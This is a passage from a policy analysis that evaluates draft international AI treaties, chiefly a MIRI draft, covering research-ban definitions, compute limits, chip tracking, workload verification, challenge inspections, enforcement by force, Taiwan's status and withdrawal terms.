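The Research Controls division of the Coalition Technical Body then classifies each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited. States must monitor controlled research and let the division review it. They must prevent prohibited research, and may not fund, teach or publish it. The draft itself puts nothing in either class, so when it took effect, a scientist could know that a project was restricted but not whether it was legal.

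Researchers in some fields could tell much more easily than others whether their work is forbidden. A chip designer could be fairly sure that it is, because the last two items have no qualifying adverbs and cover any improvement. A hospital team building a tumour detector could be fairly sure that its work is allowed, since the article encourages research on specific applications that doesn't advance general abilities.

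Someone who works on training methods for language models couldn't know before running an experiment whether it was forbidden, because only the result shows whether an improvement is dramatic. Work on applications can also turn out to be general. The transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, first appeared in a paper on machine translation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it reduced the operations needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2.

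The MIRI draft doesn't define "general-purpose" either. The European Commission's *General FAQ* uses a working test that counts a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. That compute threshold would be too high for a research ban, because researchers can show that a new method works using a much smaller model, but the test shows that regulators can define the term in a way that can be checked.

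The researcher could ask Research Controls, which has to answer questions about the boundaries, but the article sets no deadline for answers and doesn't specify whether an answer protects the person who relied on it. Under Article IX, states must set up secure channels for reporting accidental discoveries, so Scher and colleagues evidently expect honest people to do forbidden research by mistake. The same article requires penalties and has no exemption for someone who reports promptly.

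American nuclear law, which the drafts cite as a precedent, covers a clearer subject. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons and their materials secret by default, even when a private researcher produced it. A physicist can usually recognise such information. Even so, it remains unsettled whether the rule is constitutional. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a publication from printing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case.

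For medium-sized training runs, the MIRI draft takes the more promising approach of listing what is allowed. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP may use only the methods on an AI Technique Whitelist, and inspectors check the training code against it. MIRI explains that developers could use algorithms from before the agreement, while later ones would be a sign of illegal research. This cut-off date is much easier to apply than a rule that depends on an adverb.

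The whitelist has no entries yet, however, and the draft doesn't say what counts as a single technique. Almost every large run has some small novelty in its data or settings. Companies might also have to show their unpublished methods to American and Chinese inspectors to get them approved. Runs below 10²² FLOP don't need the whitelist. A new method tried at that scale could still be prohibited research under Article VIII, but no inspector would see it.

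### The missing annexes

The seven bracketed notes in the MIRI draft leave the following to future annexes:

| Place | What the annex would have to supply |
| --- | --- |
| Article II, paragraph 12 | A precise definition of AI chips |
| Article II, paragraph 14 | A fuller list of the equipment used to make AI chips |
| Article IV, paragraph 2(d) | The first procedures for monitoring approved training runs |
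| Article V, paragraph 7 | How officials oversee and certify the destruction of chips |
| Article VI, paragraph 1(a) | Definitions of chip factories, AI chips and relevant hardware, and ways to monitor production |
| Article VI, paragraph 1(b) | The manufacturing steps to monitor |
| Article VII, paragraph 6 | Details of joint research on better verification |

Four of the seven brackets concern which hardware the agreement covers, and two of those are for a definition of AI chips. Article VIII has the greatest need for an annex, to give a first list of prohibited and controlled research, but it has no bracket. The whitelist and the rules for counting FLOP have none either, so the agreement needs at least three annexes beyond the seven in brackets.

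### Clearer or narrower

The companion treaty restricts more research but is less open to interpretation. MIRI's *Article VIII* covers any improvement to "methods used to create frontier models" that makes them more capable or more efficient, however small the gain. It also covers all research into AI paradigms beyond machine learning, and training methods suited to consumer hardware. Article II defines the key term to include architectures, optimisers, data curation and training algorithms, but not prompting or other methods that do not change a model's parameters.

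Under those rules, the language-model researcher would at least know to stop and ask, and so would many people whose work is harmless, such as an engineer who makes training 2% cheaper. The MIRI draft restricts fewer of these people but is less clear about what it forbids. It keeps the definition of "methods used to create frontier models" but never uses the term in Article VIII. Restoring the term there and adding a numerical test for how large an improvement must be would combine the better parts of both texts.

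Miotti's treaty doesn't ban research, so it has less to define, but its definitions are worse. It lists six descriptions of AI that apply "together or separately", one of which is simply a set of techniques for approximating a cognitive task. It bans human-level AI, which it defines as human-level performance at "a wide variety of intellectual tasks". By December 2026, with AI proving famous theorems and completing long software projects, some governments could argue that this ban covers products already on sale, and others could point to what those products still do badly.

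Miotti's definition of FLOP counts 32-bit operations and gives no rule for converting other formats. Reading this literally, a developer who trained entirely in 16-bit or 8-bit formats could report a total of zero. His definition of compute also includes the resources used to run a model after training, so parties could disagree about what counts toward the total. The MIRI draft handles both points better because it includes a rule for different formats and defines a training run.

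### Could a treaty just ban unsafe superintelligence?

David Manheim, a co-author of a 2025 Oxford Martin School report on verifying AI agreements, thinks governments can start negotiating without settling such details. He thinks a treaty should say that building unsafe ASI is bad. Under his approach, nobody would build ASI until they were sure it was safe. If a company found a way around the rules, governments would tell it to stop and then update the rules.

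Manheim supports this with two past negotiations. In 2021 the members of the World Health Organization agreed that they urgently needed a pandemic treaty, but they had no shared idea of what it should achieve. He thinks they ended up with a jumble of commitments that require little of anyone. Nuclear negotiators shared the aim of avoiding nuclear war, and over several decades they concluded separate treaties on testing, proliferation and arsenals. He sees AI as closer to the nuclear case, because the people calling for a treaty agree on what they want to stop.

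This is a good argument for opening talks now despite the gaps in the MIRI draft, but a much weaker guide to what the final text should say. Manheim's own history includes the American and Soviet plans of 1946, which shared the goal of controlling nuclear weapons but differed on how to do it, and decades passed without a deal on proliferation.

A company also has to know whether a training run is legal before starting it, and it can't judge that from the word "unsafe" while experts disagree about what would prove an AI safe. The Chemical Weapons Convention defines its weapons by purpose, which is similar in spirit to Manheim's rule, but its inspectors have lists and quantities to help them compare a factory's stock of chemicals with the purpose its owner declares. The MIRI draft's compute limits serve the same purpose for AI, which is why the details of how compute is counted matter so much.

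The MIRI draft's definitions get a 3 on the four-step scale. Within the draft, the definition of H100-equivalent gets a 4, while the definition of ASI, without its presumption, gets only a 2. Two small corrections would raise the definition of a covered chip cluster to a 4, and negotiators could adapt much of a FLOP-counting annex from the European one. The research categories need far more work, because specialists would have to go through the field method by method and governments would probably contest the result. The companion treaty also gets a 3, because its research categories are clearer but it has no whitelist. Miotti's treaty gets a 2, because it sets numerical limits but has no reliable way to tell whether a model exceeds them.

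## Could anyone check compliance with the methods available now?

With better definitions, inspectors would know what to look for, but they would still have to find the chips, work out what the chips were computing, and notice if a few researchers were quietly improving algorithms. The MIRI draft covers these tasks in Articles V to VII, IX and X. Inspectors could begin some of them almost immediately, but nobody has yet shown that outsiders can reliably tell what a data centre is computing when the host government wants to hide it.

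| Task | Article | State of the methods in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find and register large data centres | V | Exist |
| Find clusters of a few dozen to 1,000 chips | V | Exist, but could miss many clusters |
| Track new chips from the factory | VI | Exist, but not yet as an international system |
| Tell training from inference | VII | Laboratory prototypes |
| Repeat parts of a declared job to confirm it | VII | First pilot under way |
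| Monitor use through secure features in the chips | VII | Research |
| Check that researchers obey the limits | IX | Used in other fields |
| Gather intelligence and protect whistleblowers | X | Exist, with unknown success rates |

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate how long many of these methods would take to design and put in place. They rate a method's feasibility "high" if they know of no major technological hurdle, and "medium" if fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining problems in a year. They have low confidence in most of these ratings. They also assume that governments respond to AI as forcefully as the United States did to the attacks of 11 September 2001, so it's safer to read their time estimates as the shortest plausible ones.

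### Finding the chips in 120 days

Each state must register chips with the Coalition Technical Body by the same 120-day deadline that Article V sets for consolidating them. The register must list the chips' locations, types, numbers and connections, with serial numbers where available. The state must update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Scher and Thiergart rate both a registry and a physical count of the chips as highly feasible in under a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes on-site inspection as "currently deployable", although it takes a lot of labour.

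A register contains only what owners declare, so governments would have to search sales records, electricity data and satellite images to find the rest. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Knowing who owns the chips doesn't always reveal which building they are in, though. In a search limited to large sites, Epoch AI located the facilities that hold 15% of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could also trace many of the 4.5 million chips not yet traced to an owner, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

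Satellites are good at finding the biggest data centres by their cooling equipment. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and missed all four of the smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has cooling equipment much like a hospital's, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents would escape detection if a government were actively hiding it.

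Scher and colleagues admit that small clusters are a problem for their draft agreement. They expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, call the case of 1,000 chips "unclear", and think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. They set the limit at 16 H100-equivalents partly because a lower limit would be even harder to enforce. Small clusters can still matter because, by their calculations, 1,000 H100s could reach the 10²⁴ FLOP training ceiling in 12 days and 100 could reach it in 117 days.

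The appendix also sets a different timetable from Article V. Authorities would bring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The rest would take up to two years. A state that followed this schedule exactly would breach Article V on day 121.

The appendix's deadlines are more sensible because they roughly match the time a cluster of each size would need to reach the training ceiling. Negotiators should put them into Article V, even though Scher and colleagues warn that a staged approach might give states more opportunities to hide chips.

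AI chips will be harder to find if governments wait. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that selling them to many small owners would make it much harder to consolidate them later. It recommends that governments start tracking stockpiles now and steer small buyers towards renting computing power from large data centres. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100 chips into China.

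### Following new chips from the factory

New chips are easier to track than old ones. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that make the most advanced AI chips. Article VI requires tracking of testing, packaging and assembly as well as fabrication. The drafters' precedent is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let American and Soviet inspectors monitor former missile plants for thirteen years and weigh, or sometimes x-ray, vehicles leaving them.

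Koopmanschap and Barten think this kind of tracking is technically sufficient today, because governments could halt production if it failed, since only a few companies supply the essential parts. But when Scher and Thiergart wrote their survey, they knew of no central system for tracking AI chips.

Taiwan, where most of the world's AI chips are made, is a further complication. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. Without a similar arrangement, Article VI would not cover the most important factories in the supply chain.

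Chips may soon help to show where they are. A server in a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply, which limits how far the chip can be from the server. Scher and Thiergart rated this method highly feasible within two to four years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) says the method will reportedly debut on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. The paper also describes the Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026.

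This is encouraging for catching smugglers but less reassuring to two rival governments, because Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough to resist a capable state.

### What are the chips doing?

An inspector in a data centre can count chips and check cables, but can't see whether a chip is training a new model or running an old one. Article VII lists six ways to find out, including cameras, power measurements and features built into the chips.

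*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data travelling between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on people, through whistleblowing, interviews and national intelligence. A full version of any layer could verify compliance by itself, so the system could still work if one failed.

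Only the verification layers that depend on people are close to ready. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the technical layers until research and infrastructure advance substantially. Their study also covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, while the MIRI draft covers any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents.

The power measurements have improved quickly since then. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the power use of one NVIDIA H200 chip while it ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of program. Their software used five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. They then tested four ways of disguising training. A strengthened detector caught at least 99% of the training in three cases and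 a smaller share in the fourth.

A real data centre would be harder to check. If 3% of readings were wrong across 10,000 chips, inspectors would get about 300 false readings every five seconds. They would have to combine readings over time, as *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) does. It finds that an external power meter can detect synchronous training, in which the chips work in step, inside a declared inference workload. Over a long training run, the test catches most violations within a day. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) takes a similar approach to checking declarations, but its measurements again come from a single H200. These laboratory results are good, but inspectors would still need trials in working data centres before they could accuse a government based on a power reading.

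Another method is to repeat part of the work. The operator keeps detailed records of a job, and a second data centre that both sides trust reruns small sections of it to see whether the results match. Ideally, the inspectors learn only whether the declaration was true, so the operator keeps its models and code secret. Scher and Thiergart rate this as medium feasibility and say it needs one to five years of work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) covers the related problem of verifying the data that a whole cluster exchanges with the outside world, but not whether the declared work is allowed.

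The first pilots have begun. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot system for repeating computations on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing, a startup, is testing verification methods on H100 servers. An independent, government-funded team tries to defeat these methods, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. The team's independence matters because both companies are describing their own work. Amodo also reports that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for pacing AI development.

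The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance*, published in July 2025, concludes that governments could verify rules on AI work in data centres "within a few years" if they made a serious effort. One such scheme needs special-purpose verification hardware in the data centres and a separate, mutually verified data centre for confidential checks. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on MIRI's website, proposes a system that could in principle use off-the-shelf parts and existing AI chips. Guards and inspectors would have to make sure the equipment was installed and wired correctly.

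The quickest technical option may be to limit the connections between groups of chips. In the version that Scher and Thiergart describe, up to about 128 chips can exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with everything else. The slow connections are enough for answering users' questions in text, but not for the constant exchanges that large training runs have needed so far. Scher and Thiergart think governments could put these limits in place in under a year. The limits might also block some legitimate uses, such as running models that produce images or video.

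Secure monitoring built into the chips would take much longer. Onni Aarne and colleagues estimated in 2024 that good solutions would need two to five years of development where states might try to cheat but would face serious consequences if caught. Less secure versions could be ready in months. Scher and colleagues saw no significant progress by late 2025, so they counted the development time from then.

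Once developed, the new technology must be installed in the world's chips. Scher and colleagues hope that workers could retrofit existing chips in one to two years if governments already knew where the chips were. Aarne and colleagues estimate that installation would take four years if governments had to wait for new chips. Adding these times to the development time gives a completion date between late 2028 and late 2032 with retrofitting, or between late 2031 and late 2034 without it.

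### Switching off what nobody can check

The MIRI draft has a fallback for this gap. Under paragraph 3 of Article VII, if the Coalition Technical Body finds that current methods can't provide enough assurance about some AI hardware, the owner must power it off. Inspections or other approved methods are then used to confirm that it stays off. Shutdown is easy to verify because a data centre without electricity can't train anything. Scher and Thiergart rate emergency shutdown as highly feasible in under a year.

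If the agreement took effect on 1 January 2027, states' registers would be due by 1 May. The Coalition Technical Body would begin without a director, staff or approved methods, and even the connection limits could take most of the year to install. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification would probably require continuous on-site monitoring or a shutdown until the technology matures.

Continuous monitoring would need a very large inspectorate. Suppose 500 AI data centres stayed open, each with one American and one Chinese inspector on duty at all times. Filling one post around the clock takes about five people, so this would require about 5,000 inspectors. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University says that about 100 officials enforce the Chemical Weapons Convention. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or two to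 three per facility.

A strict Coalition Technical Body would therefore have to order most of the world's large AI clusters to shut down, at least for the first few months. That would include chips running existing services such as ChatGPT, which the drafters want people to be able to keep using. A more lenient body could let the clusters run under inspectors, code reviews and temporary limits, but each government would then have to accept weaker evidence about its rival than the agreement is meant to provide.

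Compliance would be hardest to check at military and intelligence data centres. Article VII suggests protecting their secrets by giving foreign inspectors less physical access and relying more on automated checks. Those checks are the least developed part of the system, so a government might have to choose between letting inspectors in and turning the machines off.

The wording also lets chips stay on until the Coalition Technical Body finds that they are unverifiable. On the first day the Body would have nobody to make that finding, and later either the United States or China could veto the finding. Under Article VI, by contrast, chip production must stop wherever tracking is not in place, and can resume only when the Body approves the arrangements. Read literally, these rules would require the world's AI chip factories to close on the first day while unverified data centres kept running,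 which can't have been the intention. A transitional article could set interim checks and deadlines for both factories and data centres, starting with the largest clusters.

### Watching research

Under Article IX, each state's domestic agency would keep in touch with researchers in fields close to the restricted ones. The Coalition Technical Body would develop international checks, which could include interviews, monitoring of researchers' employment and auditors stationed inside high-risk organisations.

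All of these methods have precedents. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher et al., 2026) notes that inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention may interview staff, and that the US nuclear regulator has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. It also cites a centre founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. The centre also gave governments a reason to follow the scientists' careers.

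There may be few enough AI researchers to monitor. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Monitoring these people could miss research done by AI systems.

Equipment is much less useful for finding forbidden research. Scher cites an analysis which found that researchers used fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop around half of the algorithmic innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. The MIRI draft wouldn't require owners to declare a cluster that small, since its limit is 16 H100-equivalents.

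Some ideas work only at large scale, so researchers often need bigger experiments to find out which are worth pursuing. These experiments give inspectors another chance to catch the researchers. Scher also expects a ban to deter many people, and guesses that work on frontier AI would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative, and it depends on people believing that governments will enforce the law.

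Scher's list of 28 possible methods ranges from established practices to ideas that need development. In one of the more promising methods, an AI system would read a company's research code and report to inspectors only whether it had found a violation. This would protect trade secrets, but inspectors would need to know that the company had submitted all its code and that the system could review it competently and would report the result truthfully. Scher also includes polygraphs, although scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

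Article IX is less developed than the methods it mentions. It lists checks that the Coalition Technical Body "could" use, but doesn't say how often auditors may visit, which records they may see, whether researchers have to answer questions or what happens if they refuse an interview. American and Chinese officials would conduct the interviews, even when the researcher is from another country, such as India or France. The researcher's home government could observe.

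### Intelligence and whistleblowers

Secret projects would be discovered mainly through spying or tips from people who knew about them. Article X lets states use satellites, intercepted communications and other national intelligence, and forbids them to interfere with one another's lawful monitoring. Several Cold War arms treaties contain similar language. The Coalition Technical Body must give the United States and China everything it learns, so that each can reach its own conclusions.

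Scher and colleagues mention two cases in which intelligence from governments helped IAEA inspectors: Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment and North Korea's undeclared plutonium production. They think AI projects are harder to spot, because chips and data centres are their only inputs with a notable physical footprint, and research needs relatively few chips.

Whistleblower programmes could start without new technology. Under Article X, states must protect people who report violations, along with their families, and offer them asylum. Confidentiality agreements can't prevent anyone from making a protected report. The drafters think the lack of comparable protection weakens nuclear inspections.

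The MIRI draft has no financial rewards for whistleblowers, partly because states may see them as payments for betraying one's country. Scher's later work is more favourable to rewards and cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement would need another source of money, because a government running a secret project is unlikely to pay a fine that funds the reward.

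Baker and colleagues say whistleblower programmes are ready to use, but that it is unclear how well they would work, because this depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A large hidden data centre needs builders, technicians and suppliers, any of whom might report it, while three researchers with a small cluster could be much harder to catch.

A good tip could lead to a challenge inspection, which the United States and China would both have to approve. The precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has a detailed procedure for these inspections, but Scher notes that no state has ever used its right to request one, so the procedure is untested in practice.

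### The other drafts, and the grades

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which set compute thresholds. They find that the proposals focus more on monitoring known facilities than on finding hidden ones. Only the MIRI draft would consolidate chips into monitored facilities, and it has the widest set of search methods among the four with thresholds.

*A Narrow Path* relies on satellites, aircraft and electricity data to find hidden sites, but has no whistleblower protections. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* includes no method for finding hidden sites. It relies on remote shutdown features and cryptographic proof of what a model's training involved, so it depends more on technology that isn't ready. A third proposal, for a "pause button" on AI development, includes inspectors and cameras but also has no method for finding hidden sites.

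Miotti's compute cap treaty and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty both get a 2 for verification on the four-step scale, because neither sets out how inspections would work.

The MIRI draft gets a 3. Articles V and VI assign clear tasks, but they need definitions, monitoring procedures and a consistent timetable. Article VII also gets a 3, though its missing annex can't be written properly until engineers finish and test the methods. Article IX gets a 2 because it names possible checks without giving inspectors definite powers. In Article X, the rule against interfering with national monitoring gets a 4, and the whistleblower provisions a 3 until somebody sets up the secure reporting channels.

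## Who would run the agreement, and what happens when a country cheats or leaves?

In the MIRI draft, the Executive Council has most of the responsibility for acting on tips about secret data centres. It starts with two members, the United States and China. The council approves challenge inspections, sets policy, adopts the budget and appoints the Director-General, who runs the Coalition Technical Body for a four-year term, renewable once. The Technical Body does the daily work through seven divisions, whose tasks range from chip tracking to research controls.

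All "proactive" council decisions need consensus, and each member can veto the Technical Body's decisions. The draft doesn't define "proactive", but the omission hardly matters with only two members, because neither can outvote the other. The council may invite other countries to debate, but not to vote.

The drafters like consensus because a new American or Chinese government couldn't loosen the rules alone. But a deadlock would also stop routine business. If the two governments couldn't agree on a Director-General, the Technical Body would have no head, because the draft has no rule for appointing an acting one. The draft also has no fallback budget, but adding two sentences could fix both problems.

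### One suspected data centre

Suppose China suspects that the United States is hiding a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents. Under Article XI, China notifies the United States, the Director-General and the council. The United States must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. This may still be too slow, because at the chip speeds the drafters assume, the cluster could reach the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in about 28 hours, before the United States had to acknowledge the complaint.

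China could instead immediately request a challenge inspection under Article X. The council has to approve the inspection by consensus, and no clause stops the United States, as the accused country, from voting, so it can block the inspection.

If the United States agrees to the inspection, it must let the inspectors in within 24 hours. Until then, officials from a member state may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both countries must approve the inspectors. The Technical Body is supposed to keep lists of acceptable inspectors, but until those lists exist, the United States could delay the inspection by rejecting the people proposed.

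If the inspectors find the cluster, the council has to determine that a violation took place before it can demand extra monitoring, make the United States give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force. The United States can block that determination as well.

Other countries get no such protection. France would have no vote if the United States and China suspected a French data centre, but India would need both of them, as the council's members, to agree if it suspected an American one. The United States could also shield an ally. The rules are therefore weakest against the two countries most able to build ASI, and perhaps against their allies.

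The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX* has the opposite default, so an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote against it. In a council of 41, that takes 31 votes. The accuser and the accused can't vote, so if both have seats, the 31 must come from the other 39 members. The council may block only requests it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty, and its discussions can't delay the inspectors. The Director-General chooses the team, so the accused country can't reject individual inspectors, although it may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

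Copying the voting rule wouldn't work for a council of two, because excluding both members would leave nobody to vote. But the draft could copy the default, so that an inspection would go ahead unless the Director-General found the request frivolous. The draft's limit of 20 inspections per country per year would already restrict abuse. Such a rule could catch a country that cheats, though Washington and Beijing might well refuse it.

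The drafters rely instead on the independent verification that Article X requires of the United States and China. They believe both governments would insist on doing their own analysis anyway, and they note that the American–Soviet missile treaties left verification to the two sides.

This is a sensible way to watch large, declared sites. It is less useful for a suspected secret site, because China's suspicion already came from intelligence, and more satellite pictures may not show what the chips inside are doing. The missile treaties also gave each side a right to inspect. If the United States refused an inspection, China would have to live with its doubts, leave the agreement or consider force.

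### Would a bigger council work better?

The companion treaty on If Anyone Builds It would handle the same case differently. A majority of its 15-member council can approve a challenge inspection, and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats but no vetoes. With everyone present, China would need eight votes. The United States could vote on its own case and lobby its allies, but it couldn't stop the inspection alone. The treaty's *Article X* lets the new agency carry out the inspection itself.

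It also handles appointments better. The council can appoint or remove the Director-General by a two-thirds vote. On matters of substance, members look for consensus for 24 hours and then vote.

MIRI's researchers deliberately moved away from this design because they wanted a lighter international body that would coordinate governments and leave most of the verification to the leading powers. The US and Chinese governments would probably accept that more readily. One compromise would keep the two-member council for policy and let a larger panel approve inspections by majority vote.

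In the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, Scholefield and colleagues leave decisions to the safety institutes rather than a council. Technical experts may be better than diplomats at judging a model, but the proposal names no one to settle a disagreement about one between the American and Chinese institutes.

The MIRI draft's institutions score 3 on the four-step scale. Its organs have clear jobs, but it needs rules for deadlock, for admitting members and for handling a council member accused of cheating. The companion treaty also scores 3 but is closer to a 4, because its main gap is an unfinished annex on how to divide the elected seats. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty scores 2.

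### Sanctions, sabotage and air strikes

Article XII of the MIRI draft covers "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage and seizing chip clusters to military strikes on AI hardware. Outside emergencies, states should first try trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The target can be a member, a non-member or a private group, provided there is "credible evidence" that it is developing artificial superintelligence (ASI) or is about to.

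The article places limits on the violence. An action must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must reduce harm to civilians "wherever practical". The attacker may not use the action to take territory or change a government, and must publish a statement that identifies its targets and the conditions for stopping. It must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ended, the target verifiably gives up or destroys the equipment, or the attacker decides that the threat has passed. Other members promise not to retaliate against measured actions, a promise that also appears in *Article XII* of the companion treaty.

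A state doesn't need the council's permission to attack. The council reviews the attack afterwards, and the United States and China can each block a finding against themselves. So China would need American consent to inspect the suspected data centre, but not to attack it. This seems to be the most dangerous flaw in the draft, because an inspection is easier to block than an attack.

A chemical weapons case shows why the order matters. In April 2018, a coalition led by the United States bombed Syrian targets a week after a chemical attack in Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) questions the choice of one target and argues that the coalition should have requested a challenge inspection instead. The coalition had that option, but under the MIRI draft, the suspected country could veto the inspection.

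### Would such an attack be legal?

The UN Charter bans the threat or use of force against other states, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and under Article 51 a state can defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Article XII of the draft agreement relies on the second. The drafters argue that states may have to act in self-defence before an attack, because ASI built anywhere could kill everyone and could act very quickly.

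Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first when an attack is about to happen. Far fewer accept a strike against a danger that might develop later. A training run looks much more like the second case, because it isn't an armed attack and its developers may sincerely believe the result will be safe. The drafters can reply that waiting for an attack is pointless if nobody would survive it. If they are right about ASI, that is a strong moral argument. But accepting it as law would stretch self-defence to cover a risk whose size experts still dispute, and other governments could use the same reasoning against other technologies.

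There is some precedent for members agreeing in advance to let one another use force. The African Union's founding treaty lets the Union intervene in a member state in cases of genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. But the Union's assembly makes that decision, rather than any government that thinks its evidence is credible. The UN Charter also takes priority over any treaty that conflicts with it, and a treaty can't take away the rights of a state that never joined. The legal case for Article XII is therefore weakest against non-members.

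The drafters cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the 1998 bombing of Iraq, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These cases show that governments sometimes use force to stop weapons programmes, but they don't establish that it is permitted. The drafters acknowledge that similar agreements usually don't mention force, but they include it because they think clear warnings deter better and because writing the rules down allows them to set limits.

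The Security Council offers a safer legal route against most countries. It can impose sanctions or authorise force, and every UN member has to comply with its decisions. The council referred to that duty, under Article 25 of the UN Charter, in its resolution on the Iran nuclear deal (in a collection from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). If the United States and China both wanted to stop a third country's project, they would still need to persuade enough other members and avoid a veto from Russia, Britain or France. The council could not act against the United States or China themselves, because each can veto its resolutions.

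Negotiators could keep Article XII's sanctions and its limits on violence, require an appeal to the Security Council before any use of force, and leave self-defence to the UN Charter. These changes would make the agreement a slightly weaker deterrent, but more governments could sign it.

The MIRI draft gets a 2 for enforcement. Article XI alone would get a 3, but Article XII lowers the score because two rival governments would almost certainly disagree about what counts as credible evidence. The companion treaty gets a 3, since its council can reach a finding by majority, and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty gets a 1. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which governments have signed, sets no specific sanctions for violations. Lawyers cited in Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first 'binding' treaty on AI and human rights* describe the convention's compliance mechanism as vague and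 based on reporting.

### Where Taiwan fits

The drafters hope that Taiwan will declare itself bound by the agreement and accept inspections, as it does for nuclear material. That would help inspectors check its chip factories, but Taiwan's legal position would remain unclear. Read literally, Article I's ban on non-members owning such factories would deny Taiwan its own chip industry, and Article XII would apply to it as a non-member.

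Inspections raise a second problem, because the inspectors who approve training runs on site would include a Chinese official. Most governments in Taipei would not welcome this. Article X also requires "the nation in which the site is present" to give access for a challenge inspection, and China and Taiwan disagree about which nation that is for a site in Taiwan.

The World Trade Organization worked around the same dispute by admitting Taiwan in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", a month after China joined. An AI agreement could admit "separate chip-producing territories", state that membership has no effect on questions of sovereignty, and send inspectors from third countries. Negotiators would need to agree on these terms before countries sign.

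### Who pays, and what do other countries get?

In the MIRI draft, only Executive Council members pay for the regular budget. The United States and China would therefore cover all of it at first, and would have to agree on how to split it. If each of the 5,000 inspectors estimated earlier cost $200,000 a year, the total would be $1 billion a year, which they could easily afford. A bigger risk is that one of them stops paying during a dispute. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that falls far enough behind on its payments loses its vote, but the MIRI draft has no penalty for falling behind.

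The companion treaty divides the agency's costs among all members, on a scale based on the UN's, and allows voluntary contributions for safety research. Charging every member makes the agency less dependent on two governments but gives small countries a reason to stay out.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team recognises that small countries may hesitate over the cost, and suggests technical help and cost-sharing for poorer members, as well as access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work. Countries that stayed out would lose chip supplies and face import bans on their AI services. The team also worries that researchers would move to non-member countries, so it proposes paying former AI developers to do safer research and threatening to arrest anyone who moves abroad to continue banned work.

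The draft sets out penalties in much more detail than rewards. Members can buy AI chips with a presumption of approval and keep using them under supervision, but no article promises poorer countries money, computing time or technical assistance. These countries would be accepting inspections now in return for benefits that the United States and China might offer later. The law article *Treaty-Following AI* lists the continued enforcement of early promises to share AI's benefits among the main hurdles for such agreements. Adding a short article to the draft that guarantees a share of computing time would make the offer more believable.

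### Leaving the agreement

A member may withdraw under Article XV if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. This is standard arms-control language, but the conditions for leaving are much tougher than usual. The country must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year, it must hand over or disable all its covered chip clusters and other "ASI-enabling assets", including equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, it can still be a target of Protective Actions.

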